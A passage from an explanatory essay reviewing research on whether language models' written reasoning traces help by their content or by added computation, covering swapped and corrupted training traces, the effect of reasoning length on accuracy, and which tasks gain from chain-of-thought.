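Valmeekam and colleagues also tried swapping only some of the traces. Accuracy on Wilson mazes was 65% with a quarter of the traces swapped, 62% with half and 60% with three quarters, but it was at least as high with all of them swapped as with none. They conclude that traces help by being consistent, whether or not they are correct. Accuracy may instead drop on mixed data because the model has to learn two skills, following a trace and solving the maze without one, from fewer examples of each.

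### Reinforcement learning and trace length

Valmeekam and colleagues then trained the models with reinforcement learning on 10,000 new mazes. On Wilson mazes, the model trained on correct traces improved from 79.9% to 89.6%, with trace validity staying around 98%, while the model trained on swapped traces reached 99.5%. On random-wall mazes, the correct-trace model improved from 56.2% to 89.1%, but its trace validity fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Reasoning models also get most of their reward for final answers, so their traces could lose validity in the same way, though this happened with only one of the two kinds of maze.

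The team then compared the length of the Wilson model's traces with the length of A*'s own traces for the same mazes. The rank correlation was 0.98 on Wilson mazes, meaning the model's traces were longer where A*'s were longer, but only 0.02 on random-wall mazes. Given 100 grids with no maze between start and goal, the model solved only 5 and often kept generating until it reached its length limit. Valmeekam and colleagues' claim that trace length is largely unrelated to difficulty holds only for mazes unlike those in training.

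### Swapped traces in a pretrained model

In an appendix, Valmeekam and colleagues repeat the experiment with Qwen3-8B, a pretrained language model. They finetune it on 50,000 Wilson mazes, with the A* traces written as English sentences.

| Finetuning data | Wilson | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trace | 99.7 | 78.2 | 61.5 |
| Correct traces | 100.0 | 99.3 | 53.4 |
| Swapped traces | 98.0 | 76.6 | 38.1 |

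Valmeekam and colleagues consider their Qwen results largely consistent with the earlier ones, because the model solved only 1.3% of Wilson mazes before finetuning and 98.0% after training on swapped traces. However, training without traces worked slightly better, so the swapped traces did not help. Correct traces added 21 points on depth-first mazes. They note that Qwen may have learned about mazes in pretraining, which would explain why it needed so little help.

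### Wrong digits and misplaced steps

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, finetuned a much larger pretrained model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on 4,618 long maths solutions written by the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview. They then repeated the training with damaged solutions. The scores are averages over four maths tests.

| Training traces | Average score |
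|---|---|
| None (before finetuning) | 56.7 |
| Correct | 66.3 |
| Ending in wrong answers | 63.1 |
| 50% / 70% / 100% of digits replaced at random | 64.2 / 62.0 / 2.7 |
| 33% / 67% / 100% of steps shuffled | 62.3 / 57.2 / 56.1 |
| 33% / 67% / 100% of steps deleted | 62.3 / 53.5 / 49.5 |
| 33% / 67% / 100% of steps replaced from other problems | 63.7 / 52.0 / 44.5 |

Training on traces with wrong final answers gained 6.4 points, two thirds of the 9.6 gained from correct ones. Most of the difference comes from three problems on the 30-problem AIME, so it could be noise. A trace that ends in a wrong answer may still contain mostly sound steps.

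The collapse at 100% of digits is probably sudden because the right digit remains the most common one until then. When 70% of the digits are replaced at random, a given digit is still right 37% of the time, including the 7% of cases where the random digit happens to match, and each wrong digit appears only 7% of the time. A model that already knows arithmetic can therefore learn to prefer the right digit. At 100%, all ten digits are equally likely, so the traces no longer indicate which is right. If the replacement also covered the final answers, which Li and colleagues don't specify, the model would have learned to answer at random as well.

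Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters and the content of its steps hardly does. But whether one step follows from another depends on what both steps state. When every step was replaced with one from another problem, the trace stayed roughly the same length and each step was still coherent, yet the model scored 12 points lower after training than before. It wrote, for example, "Case 2" without a "Case 1". This experiment is the closest counterpart to training on swapped maze traces, but it had the opposite effect.

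Deleting steps does less harm when the traces are more repetitive. In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026), researchers deleted 10% to 30% of the steps from training traces for Qwen3-8B. Performance fell much more with traces from GPT-OSS-120B than with those from DeepSeek-R1. Deleting 20% of DeepSeek-R1's steps even raised the score on one hard maths test by 5% in relative terms.

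The source of the training text can matter too. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that finetuning on model-written solutions with wrong final answers can work better than finetuning on correct solutions written by people. The paper attributes this to differences in distribution, meaning which words and patterns are common in each set of solutions.

### Wrong facts and shortened searches

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues presented their overall argument at a major machine-learning conference in 2026, in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* Besides the maze experiments and Li and colleagues' results, the paper cites a maze model called Dualformer and a study of question answering.

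*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) studies question answering. In one example, the model reads a list of jobs with dates and must say where else Morus Hasratyan worked while he was at Haigazian University from 1965 to 1966. A correct trace contains the relation between the dates ("during") and the fact that answers the question, a job at the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. An incorrect trace contains a different relation and a different fact but is still followed by the right answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on questions about dates, questions from web searches, and bAbI, a set of simple reasoning puzzles.

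| Model and questions | No trace | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, dates | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, dates | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, dates | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, web searches | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, web searches | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, bAbI | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, bAbI | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

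Incorrect traces beat correct ones in three of the seven rows. However, correct traces gave little or no gain over no traces in every row except Qwen3-1.7B on web searches, where the gain was clear and incorrect traces recovered 74% of it. The models trained on incorrect traces may also have written traces that were less wrong than their training data. On the date questions, the two small models trained on wrong facts still named the right fact 57% and 74% of the time, according to the study's own scoring.

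In *Dualformer*, Su, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on A* traces with parts removed at random. For each example, they either kept the whole trace or removed one of the following: the "close" entries; the "close" entries and the costs; the "close" entries, the costs and 30% of the "create" entries; or the entire trace. They scored each path from 0 to 1, with 1 for a shortest path. On 30 × 30 mazes, Dualformer averaged 0.993 when it wrote a trace, compared with 0.964 for a model trained on complete traces, and its traces were little more than half as long.

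Kambhampati and colleagues count this as a gain from wrong traces, arguing that removing steps at random destroys the meaning of the search. That seems too strong, because the remaining entries still describe the right maze and show which cells the search reached. The experiment therefore shows that a partial record is enough.

Dualformer's results without a trace are more informative. It averaged 0.906 when it gave the path immediately, while a model trained only on paths averaged 0.500. Neither model wrote a trace before answering, so extra computation at answer time can't explain the difference. Dualformer must have learned something from the traces during training that it could use without writing one.

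### A test on school maths

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer, Kambhampati and colleagues, 2026) applied the swapping test to iGSM, a set of artificial word problems. A typical problem gives the number of manatees in each salt marsh and the number of organs of each type in each manatee, and asks for the number of organs in each marsh. A program can check whether every step uses the right quantities. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so 21 + 18 = 16. Always answering 0 scores about 15%.

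The researchers trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on problems of up to 15 operations. In addition to swapping traces, they scrambled the tokens in only the first part of each trace.

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 |
| First 30% scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 |
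| All scrambled | 66.6 | 4.8 | 1.8 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 |
| No trace | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 |

Swapped traces did slightly worse than no traces, so the 81.7% is not evidence that they helped. With the first 30% of sentences scrambled, the model still did far better on 15-operation problems than with no traces, even though none of its traces passed the checker. But a trace can fail a strict check and still contain much of the information the answer needs. Here, the scrambled part kept the names and values from the right problem, and the sentences after it were intact.

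The model trained on correct traces shows this too. On problems with 23 operations, 750 of its 2,376 correct answers had invalid traces. In 234 of these, a step used the wrong quantity but still got the right value, for example because the right and wrong quantities were both 21. In another 119, a later multiplication by zero kept the mistake from affecting the answer. Such errors make the trace invalid, but they don't show that the model ignored it.

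### Why mismatched traces might help

Swapped traces may have helped the small maze models by giving them extra computation. The tokens of a swapped trace can attend to the real maze, so the model could use them to work out the path, much as Pfau and colleagues' model used dots to compute sums. If this were common, swapped traces should also have beaten no traces on school maths and in Qwen3-8B, but they didn't.

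The information that a swapped trace still contains may matter more. A trace from any maze shows which coordinates are neighbors and that each move adds one to the cost. A model that starts from random weights has to learn this from its training data, and the paths alone are short, so they contain few examples. Qwen3-8B probably knew it already. The school-maths models trained on about 51 million different problems, a hundred times the number of mazes, so they may have learned the basics from the answers alone. Dualformer's gain when it writes no trace also fits this explanation.

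Bhambri and colleagues suggest that models learn the format of a trace but not its meaning. This could explain why wrong traces do little harm, but not why they raise accuracy from 10% to 83%. Regularization could explain a rise if having to predict varied traces keeps a model from memorizing paths. Su and colleagues suspect memorization in their model trained only on paths, which seldom found more than two different routes in 64 attempts. But on school maths, the extra material lowered accuracy.

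Making a model trained on swapped traces answer without a trace would test whether it needs the extra tokens at answer time. Training on the same number of dots or random tokens would test whether the extra tokens need to resemble a search. The fully scrambled school-maths traces come close to the second test, since they contain the same tokens as correct traces in random order. Models trained on them did worse than models trained without traces. But models trained on heavily scrambled traces often failed to stop writing on harder problems, which could hide a benefit from the added computation.

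### From mazes to reasoning models

Kambhampati and colleagues propose that intermediate tokens are learned additions to the prompt. They suggest that some extra text makes the right answer to a given problem more likely, and that training teaches the model to produce such text, whether or not people can understand it. In Quanta Magazine, Kambhampati says that the model is doing "approximate retrieval" from its training data, and that describing a solution step by step would be harder for it than guessing the answer.

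The proposal is broad enough to include ordinary reasoning, since "23 − 20 = 3" is also text that makes the right answer more likely. It also fits the swapped models poorly, because Kambhampati and colleagues describe additions tailored to each problem, and training on swapped traces doesn't teach a model to fit its trace to the maze.

Bubeck bases his case for reasoning on what current models achieve. In May 2026, an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a well-known open question in mathematics, and Bubeck told the magazine that anyone could look at the chain of thought. OpenAI released only a summary, which two experts had rewritten with the help of another model, so outsiders can't check the original steps. Bubeck also dismissed an Apple study that had found sharp limits to AI reasoning, blaming a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. That reply doesn't address the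 maze results, which are about how traces help rather than how hard a problem a model can solve.

All the researchers interviewed for the essay accepted that failures in smaller, open models may not carry over to the newest commercial ones. Results from pretrained models already give reason for caution, since swapped traces added nothing to Qwen3-8B's performance and steps from other problems made Qwen2.5-32B worse. Results from small models may be more informative about problems that need many steps in sequence. On school maths, the model trained on swapped traces solved nearly every problem with up to four operations, but with 20 operations it scored close to what always answering 0 would score. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar mazes change the layout of a fixed grid, whereas longer maths problems need more serial computation, which a mismatched trace can't support.

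## How accuracy changes with the length of the reasoning

If a chain of thought helped only by adding computation, a longer one should help more, or at worst make no difference. Results with filler text roughly fit this prediction in Claude Opus 4.5, whose accuracy gain from counting levels off within a few hundred tokens. With written reasoning, accuracy often rises with length up to a point and then falls. The extra text may not cause the fall, because models also write more on problems that are hard for them.

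### Longer demonstrations and forced continuation

In *The Impact of Reasoning Step Length on Large Language Models* (2024), Jin, Yu and colleagues lengthened the few-shot demonstrations for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 without adding facts about the problems. The added steps restated the question, explained a word in it, summarized the state so far, wrote an equation or checked the answer. In a separate test without demonstrations, they added "you must think more steps" to the prompt "Let's think step by step". The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

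| Test | Ordinary demonstrations | Longer demonstrations | "Step by step" | "More steps" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 94.0 | 97.2 | 91.5 | 95.2 |
| GSM8K | 65.8 | 78.8 | 64.1 | 76.1 |
| AQuA | 65.0 | 64.0 | 55.6 | 62.1 |
| SingleEq | 92.0 | 92.7 | 87.4 | 87.4 |
| SVAMP | 81.9 | 83.7 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) | 65.3 | 70.3 | 58.3 | 72.6 |
| Joining the last letters of names | 73.5 | 71.2 | 69.0 | 69.0 |
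| Tracking coin flips | 93.0 | 99.0 | 93.0 | 97.0 |

Longer demonstrations raised six of the eight scores. The gains are somewhat inflated, because Jin and colleagues report scores for the number of added steps that worked best on each test. When they had GPT-4 shorten the demonstrations by merging neighboring sentences without losing information, accuracy fell to about the level of prompting without demonstrations.

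They conclude that the length of the reasoning matters more than its accuracy, partly because demonstrations containing an error still worked well on arithmetic. But the errors were mild. In one demonstration, Joan has 10 books and Tom has 38, and the reasoning gives "10 + 8 = 48" but then gives the correct sum, 10 + 38 = 48, in the next sentence. On logic problems such as the coin flips, a single error often made the whole chain of reasoning go wrong, much as false facts did in Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh's sports questions.

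Wang and Reid object that the added steps of rereading the question and checking the answer may be useful in themselves, and that new demonstrations change what kind of reasoning the model writes as well as how much. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of length from the effect of content.

*How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) tested various prompts for shortening a model's reasoning. A model tended to solve a given question only if its reasoning exceeded some minimum number of tokens, and accuracy depended more on the length of the reasoning than on how it was shortened. Added computation could explain this minimum, but so could content, since a model that needs to write down five intermediate results needs enough tokens to do so.

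Budget forcing lengthens a model's own reasoning by blocking its attempt to stop and adding the word "Wait". This raised the accuracy of s1-32B, a reasoning model from 2025, from 50% to 57% on the 2024 AIME, or from 15 problems solved to 17. The gain is small, and "Wait" is also a cue to look for a mistake. A row of dots as long as the added reasoning would be a useful control. Wang and Reid also cite work by Ghosal and colleagues in which additional thinking first raised accuracy and then lowered it.

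### A peak at a middle length

In *When More is Less*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) controlled the length of the reasoning. They trained small GPT-2 models on sums such as 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7, with solutions that varied in the number of additions per step. One solution adds a single number at a time and takes six steps. Another takes two steps, first computing 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 and then 10 + 5 + 6 + 7 = 28. A control token specified how many additions to do in each step, so the researchers could compare lengths on the same kind of problem.

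For sums with 24 additions, accuracy was 96% with 5 steps, 95% with 6, 94% with 8, 89% with 12 and 68% with 24. Accuracy was also low for very short solutions, because each step was too hard. The best length was longer for sums with more additions and shorter for models with more layers. Wu and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers, and the model shifted toward the 5-step solutions.

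A 6-layer model trained only on solutions of the best length outperformed a 9-layer model trained on a mixture of lengths. If computation alone mattered, the 9-layer model should have done better, because it was deeper and could also vary the length of its solutions.

Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5 models on hard competition problems. They sampled 60 solutions of varied length for each of 30 problems. The most accurate length fell from 14 steps for the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 4 for the 72-billion-parameter model. For the larger model, the longest solutions were as much as 40 points less accurate than those of the best length. These figures are less reliable than the GPT-2 results, because each best length was chosen from several noisy averages and a solution may be long because the attempt went badly.

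### How small errors add up

A simple calculation, meant only as an illustration, shows how a peak can arise. Suppose a problem has difficulty 12 and the model splits it evenly into k steps. Each step fails with probability 0.01 × (12/k)², so larger steps are much riskier. Each step also has a 2% chance of an unrelated slip, such as miscopying a number. If any error ruins the answer, then

accuracy = [(1 − 0.01 × (12/k)²) × 0.98]ᵏ

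With two steps, each step has a 0.36 chance of failing and a separate 0.02 chance of a slip, so accuracy is (0.64 × 0.98)² = 39%. The second row below leaves out slips, and the third uses a formula from Wu and colleagues.

| Number of steps | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 39% | 63% | 71% | 70% | 58% |
| Illustration without slips | 41% | 69% | 83% | 89% | 94% |
| Wu and colleagues' formula | 6% | 14% | 16% | 16% | 13% |

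Dividing a problem into more, smaller steps always helps if the model never slips. With slips, accuracy peaks at 8 or 9 steps, because each further step makes the others only slightly easier but adds another 2% risk of a slip. Doubling the problem's difficulty moves the peak to about 17 steps. For a more capable model, whose steps fail a quarter as often, the peak is at about 4 steps.

Wu and colleagues use the same structure with different error rates. For a sum with T additions in N steps, their formula is

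accuracy = α × [(1 − T/C) × (1 − T/(N × M))]ᴺ

Here M is the most additions the model can do in one step, C is the most it can handle in a whole problem, and α is a constant. The first factor corresponds to the slips and the second to the failed steps. The paper proves that accuracy rises and then falls with N, and that the best N grows with T and shrinks with M. The table uses T = 12, M = 8, C = 600 and α = 1, which gives the same 2% slip rate and a peak in the same place.

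The peak is much lower because the failure rate in Wu and colleagues' formula is proportional to the size of a step. Cutting a step in half produces two steps that each fail half as often, so the expected number of failures stays at T/M, or 1.5 here, however long the chain is. In the illustration, each half fails a quarter as often as the whole step, so splitting reduces the expected number of failures. Wu and colleagues extend their proof to more general error rates. Their slip rate also rises with the difficulty of the problem, which explains another of their findings, that harder sums need larger steps as well as more of them. In the illustration, the best step size stays about the same as problems get harder.

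Neither version fully explains the GPT-2 results. An accuracy of 96% over 5 steps implies an error rate of about 0.8% per step. At that rate, accuracy over 24 steps would be 82%, and smaller steps should raise it further, but the measured accuracy was 68%. Something besides the accumulation of errors must make long chains less reliable. For example, the model may continue from the wrong step more often.

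Both versions also assume that a model never corrects a mistake. Reasoning models often do, as von Recum and colleagues found when they inserted wrong steps, so the decline isn't inevitable. Where errors accumulate, the model must be relying on what it wrote, because a wrong number would do no harm if the tokens only provided room for computation.

### Reasoning after the answer is found

A long chain may also be wasteful without being harmful. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, asked QwQ-32B-Preview for the sum of 2 and 3. The model reached 5 after 39 tokens, but its full response took 901 tokens and gave 13 solutions, including conversions to binary and Roman numerals.

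On three sets of maths problems, the first solution in a correct response was already right more than 92% of the time. The later solutions still have some value. If they supplied the right answer in 8% of correct responses, they would account for about 7 of the 93 percentage points the model scored on MATH-500.

Chen and colleagues then trained the model on its own correct responses, favoring the shorter ones with fewer redundant solutions. Its output on MATH-500 became 48.6% shorter, with no loss of accuracy. About half of the computation was therefore unnecessary, at least after retraining. If reasoning tokens helped only by adding computation, we would expect accuracy to fall, unless the gain from more tokens had already leveled off.

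### Questions on which more reasoning hurts

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer. They found no such decline on standard arithmetic tests, including GSM8K, so they wrote their own tasks. In one, the prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asks for the number of fruits, which is always 2.

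They varied length in two ways. In the controlled setup, they asked for different amounts of reasoning, either by prompting with a token budget and words from "don't think" to "ultrathink" or by using the built-in settings of OpenAI's models. In the natural setup, they sampled five responses to each question and ranked them by length.

With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 answered nearly every fruit question correctly. With long reasoning, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% in both setups. When the distractions were pieces of Python code, accuracy fell to about 80% in the controlled setup. On the Python version, OpenAI's o3 became more accurate with more reasoning, so the effect varies between models.

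The models' reasoning text suggests why they fail. They often mention the simple answer, then return to the irrelevant details and try to use them. They also treat easy questions as famous hard ones. One question states that in a room of n people there is a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. Models responded by trying to solve the birthday paradox.

In another task, the models predicted students' grades from their habits. Hours of study were the best predictor, with a 0.73 correlation to the real grades. As its reasoning grew longer, Opus 4 gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Solved examples in the prompt largely prevented this shift. The examples don't reduce the computation, so the harm seems to come from what the model considers when it has nothing to check its ideas against.

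### Whether the extra text causes the errors

Models write more on problems they find hard, so wrong answers tend to have longer reasoning even if length does no harm. Comparing responses to the same question reduces this problem. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) did so and found that, on average, the shortest chains scored 2.2 to 15.7 points higher on maths tests than randomly chosen ones. The longest scored 5.4 to 18.8 points lower than random chains across all tests. These differences may still not be due to length, because a model may take a wrong turn in one attempt and not in another. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) reports that QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1 switch approaches more often in responses that turn out wrong, which also makes those responses longer.

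A comment on the LessWrong post *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* makes the same objection to Gema and colleagues' results, suggesting that confusion may cause both the length and the errors. The paper's data support this for DeepSeek-R1. With five distractors in the fruit question, its accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest responses to 30% in its longest, but asking it for longer reasoning produced no such fall. The objection is weaker for Opus 4, whose accuracy declined in both setups. Even there, a word like "ultrathink" in the request may cue the model to treat an easy question as hard.

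In 2026, Wang and Reid tried to remove the effect of bad attempts. They sampled many responses to each question from 25 open-weight models, then paired a short response with one at least 1.5 times as long that followed the same plan. A language model judged whether the plans matched. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the longer responses were on MATH-500, with separate results for each of two judges.

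| Models | Difference, Qwen3 as judge | Difference, Claude Opus 4.8 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1's distilled models | +1.9 | +3.2 |
| Other reasoning models | −0.5 | −0.7 |
| Models without reasoning training | +0.4 | −2.4 |

For most reasoning models, length had almost no effect on accuracy when the plan was the same. In one Qwen3 model, the correlation between length and accuracy was −0.25 across all responses but close to zero in pairs matched by plan. Where longer responses were more accurate, they contained more checking of results. Restating or elaborating on earlier text made no difference.

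The matching also excludes cases where a model solves a problem, keeps reasoning and switches to another approach, because the two responses then no longer share a plan. Length could hurt accuracy in those cases. Wang and Reid's result therefore shows that wordiness is mostly harmless, but it doesn't show that extended reasoning is harmless.

In a second experiment, they set the length directly. They wrote concise and wordy versions of a model's solution with the same calculations, replaced the numbers with placeholders, and had the model answer from each version. The wordy versions usually raised accuracy by 1 to 4 points, but there were large exceptions, including a gain of 27.6 points for one model on joining letters and a loss of 20.6 for another on coin flips. They attribute the usual gain to the content and quality of the prose, because fluent padding without reasoning had recovered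 little or no accuracy in their tests.

This evidence comes from open-weight models. Quanta Magazine notes that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their models' raw reasoning, so outsiders can't match those models' responses by plan.

### The Tower of Hanoi

The Apple study that Bubeck dismissed, *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), made puzzles harder instead of varying the length of the reasoning on a fixed problem. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 255 for eight disks. Reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that they also wrote fewer tokens beyond their limit, even though the puzzles required more moves.

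Critics pointed out that some of the puzzles had no solution, and argued that listing every move tests the ability to sustain a long output as much as the ability to plan. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) asked several models of the same kind for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. In preliminary tests they nearly always succeeded, using under 5,000 tokens. This shows that the models can state the well-known procedure, but not that they can carry it out for hundreds of moves.

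The Apple researchers replied that the models had not run out of room for their output. With eight disks, which take 255 moves, the first wrong move typically came after about 40. With ten disks, which take 1,023 moves, it came within about the first 100. Accumulated slips could explain much of this. If each move had a 1% chance of error, a model would complete 255 moves about 8% of the time and 1,023 moves almost never. But slips don't explain why the models wrote less on the hardest puzzles.

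Newer models may have raised or removed the limit. In Quanta Magazine, Bubeck says that models from GPT-5.5 onward don't have the problem, while Kambhampati says that newer models have pushed the limit further, but unevenly. Neither gives figures. Bubeck also says it would be interesting to revisit the results.

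## Which tasks gain from written reasoning

Each explanation of the benefit implies a different pattern of gains across tasks. If written tokens help by storing intermediate results, they should help most on tasks where each step depends on the last. If they help by adding parallel computation, they should help most on tasks that split into independent parts. If the benefit comes from a general cue to be careful, it should be similar wherever the model has room to improve.

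### Gains in maths, logic and symbols

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, searched 4,642 conference papers and found 110 that compared a chain of thought with direct answers. The average gain was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 on maths and 6.9 on logic. Written reasoning raised average performance from 45.5 to 56.9 across these three kinds of task, and from 56.1 to 56.8 on everything else.

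A cue that specifically gets the model to calculate would fit this difference. A general cue doesn't explain it, because both groups had plenty of room to improve.

Published comparisons depend on which tasks researchers choose to report, so Sprague and colleagues also ran their own tests on 20 datasets with 14 models. Gains from written reasoning reached 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on a set of competition problems, while most tests of common sense, language understanding and reading comprehension showed little or no gain. But 59 of 182 comparisons on knowledge, common sense and informal reasoning showed a significant gain, even after a strict correction for multiple testing.

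Of those 59 gains, 26 were on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, or its harder version, MMLU-Pro. Both exams include maths, so the researchers separated the questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response. Questions with an equals sign accounted for up to 95% of the gain on MMLU. Because the split also uses the response, it includes questions in any subject where the model calculated. The result is therefore evidence as much about which reasoning is useful as about which questions need it.

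These results come from models prompted to reason. *Code-enabled language models can outperform reasoning models on diverse tasks* (2025) compares ordinary models with versions trained to reason and reports a similar pattern. The gains were largest in formal reasoning and smaller in following instructions, and performance on some tasks got worse.

### Making a plan and carrying it out

Sprague and colleagues had models write plans for solving maths problems as short Python programs, then compared three ways to finish: the model answered at once, worked through the program step by step, or left the program to a Python interpreter. In one problem, Courtney says that there were 48 people, and Kelly says that Courtney overstated the number by 20%. The plan is to divide 48 by 1.2, and carrying it out gives 40. For logic problems, the plan was a set of formal statements, and an automatic theorem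 prover replaced the Python interpreter.

For many models and datasets, writing a plan and then answering immediately gave less than half of the gain from working through the steps. In most settings, an external solver did better still.

A written plan gives the model added computation and relevant content, but not the intermediate results. Its weak effect suggests that these results matter most. LaMDA had the same limit in 2022, when writing only the equation helped on simple word problems but not on GSM8K.

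The solver's advantage also suggests that models make mistakes when they carry out steps in writing. Letting a model run code can help more than training it to reason. *Code-enabled language models can outperform reasoning models on diverse tasks* reports these average scores on a task about typing errors: 52.3% for ordinary models with a chain of thought, 57.8% for reasoning models, and 70.2% for ordinary models that could use code.

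### Facts that training data does not connect

Written steps may help even when a model has enough layers to solve the whole problem without them. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, argue that the steps help because training data is local, meaning that it mostly mentions closely related things together. For example, an encyclopedia's page on France names the capital, and its page on Paris describes the climate, but the page on France probably doesn't describe the climate of Paris. A model asked about the climate of France's capital can first write "the capital of France is Paris" and then answer using two facts it has seen many times.

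In their general case, a model knows A and has to estimate C, but it has rarely seen the two together. If A affects C only through B, the model can go through B:

P(C | A) = Σ P(C | B) × P(B | A), summed over the possible values of B

In a made-up example, B is true 90% of the time when A is true, and C is true 80% of the time when B is true and 10% when B is false. The chance of C given A is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. A model that writes down B first will usually write "true" and then estimate 0.8, but one time in ten it will write "false" and estimate 0.1. A single chain can therefore be far off, and only the average over many chains approaches 0.73. Prystawski and colleagues averaged over ten chains.

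One study trained small transformers from scratch on data from a random network of 100 true-or-false variables. Each model saw a million samples, each showing only a cluster of neighboring variables. The researchers kept 25 strongly related pairs from ever appearing together in training, then asked the model to estimate one variable in a pair from the other.

Direct estimates for these pairs were poor and tended toward the target's overall frequency. Estimates improved when the model first wrote values for the variables in between, and it did about as well when it chose those variables itself. Writing values for the same number of irrelevant variables didn't help. That control is much like filler, so added computation can't explain the gain. Accuracy also had little relation to the length of the chain.

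The benefit disappeared when the training samples included nearly all the variables at once. It was also absent for pairs that had appeared together in training, because the model's direct estimates were already almost perfect. On this account, whether a question needs written steps may depend on the model's training data. This could help explain the large gains in maths, where single steps are common in training text but most long combinations of them are new. But the experiment used only small models and simple networks.

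### How far direct answers can go

Questions that chain facts together separate serial from parallel work more directly. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt asked models for immediate answers to questions such as which element has the atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. The model needs the age, 86, before it can look up the element, radon. Adding two numerical facts is easier to do in parallel, because the model can recall both at once and then add them.

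Claude Opus 4.5 got 85.7% of two-fact sums right when the prompt repeated the question five times. When it had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum, it got 7.3% right. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy with filler fell from 89.0% to 36.0%. Adding one more dependent step therefore reduced accuracy sharply, although models may also be bad at getting from a number to an element's name.

Recalling facts seems to cause much of the difficulty. When Greenblatt put tables of the needed facts in the prompt and repeated the problem, Opus 4.5 correctly answered all chains of two and three lookups and over 75% of four-lookup chains. A model without the tables has to use some of its layers to retrieve each fact before it can begin the next step.

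Some tasks gain from written steps even though they could be done in parallel. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports tests in which models looked up several values and added them. Without a chain of thought, models not trained to reason could handle only a few values before accuracy fell below 80%. They could handle considerably more when they wrote out the steps. Adding the values in pairs takes few rounds, so the models probably had enough layers to do the sum without writing. They may never have learned the parallel method.

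The strongest models can now answer many such problems directly. In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reported direct-answer scores for GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, on a large set of tasks. These are some of them:

| Task | Correct |
|---|---|
| Chains of up to ten lookups in the prompt | 100% |
| School maths | 97% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 89% |
| Competition maths | 77% |
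| Grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 55% |
| Sudoku | 31% |
| Crosswords | 24% |
| KenKen (arithmetic grid puzzles) | 15% |

Reasoning could add at most 3 points to Astra's score on school maths, where Sprague and colleagues found their largest gains in 2024. It could add more on competition maths, though filler alone added up to 12 points there. Sudoku and KenKen fit the serial account because each entry limits the next. Crosswords fit it less well because solving a clue depends more on knowledge and wordplay than on a long calculation.

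Astra may also have more serial depth than an ordinary transformer. Forkast, a technology news site, reports that it uses recurrent depth, a form of looping. Its perfect score on ten lookups is therefore what we would expect from the stored-results account, since a model that can do more steps internally has less need to write them down. The score is not evidence against the limits on ordinary transformers.

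The researchers summarize Astra's ability as a time horizon, which is how long people need for tasks that the model gets right half the time. Their best guess for direct answers is 15 to 40 minutes, but it depends heavily on assumptions. A simple fit gave 2.5 hours, but the task set had too few long tasks. Adding ten imaginary sets of longer tasks, all scored as failures, reduced the estimate to about 19 minutes. Among the individual tasks with usable estimates, the median horizon was 2 to 3 minutes.

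Models that can reason in writing complete much longer tasks. *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, a post by an employee of the evaluation group METR, puts the time horizon of the older Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours on software tasks. METR (2026) gives an upper bound 2.3 times its central estimate for that model. This horizon and the one without written reasoning come from different models and tasks, so their ratio doesn't measure how much reasoning adds.

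### Recalling a single fact

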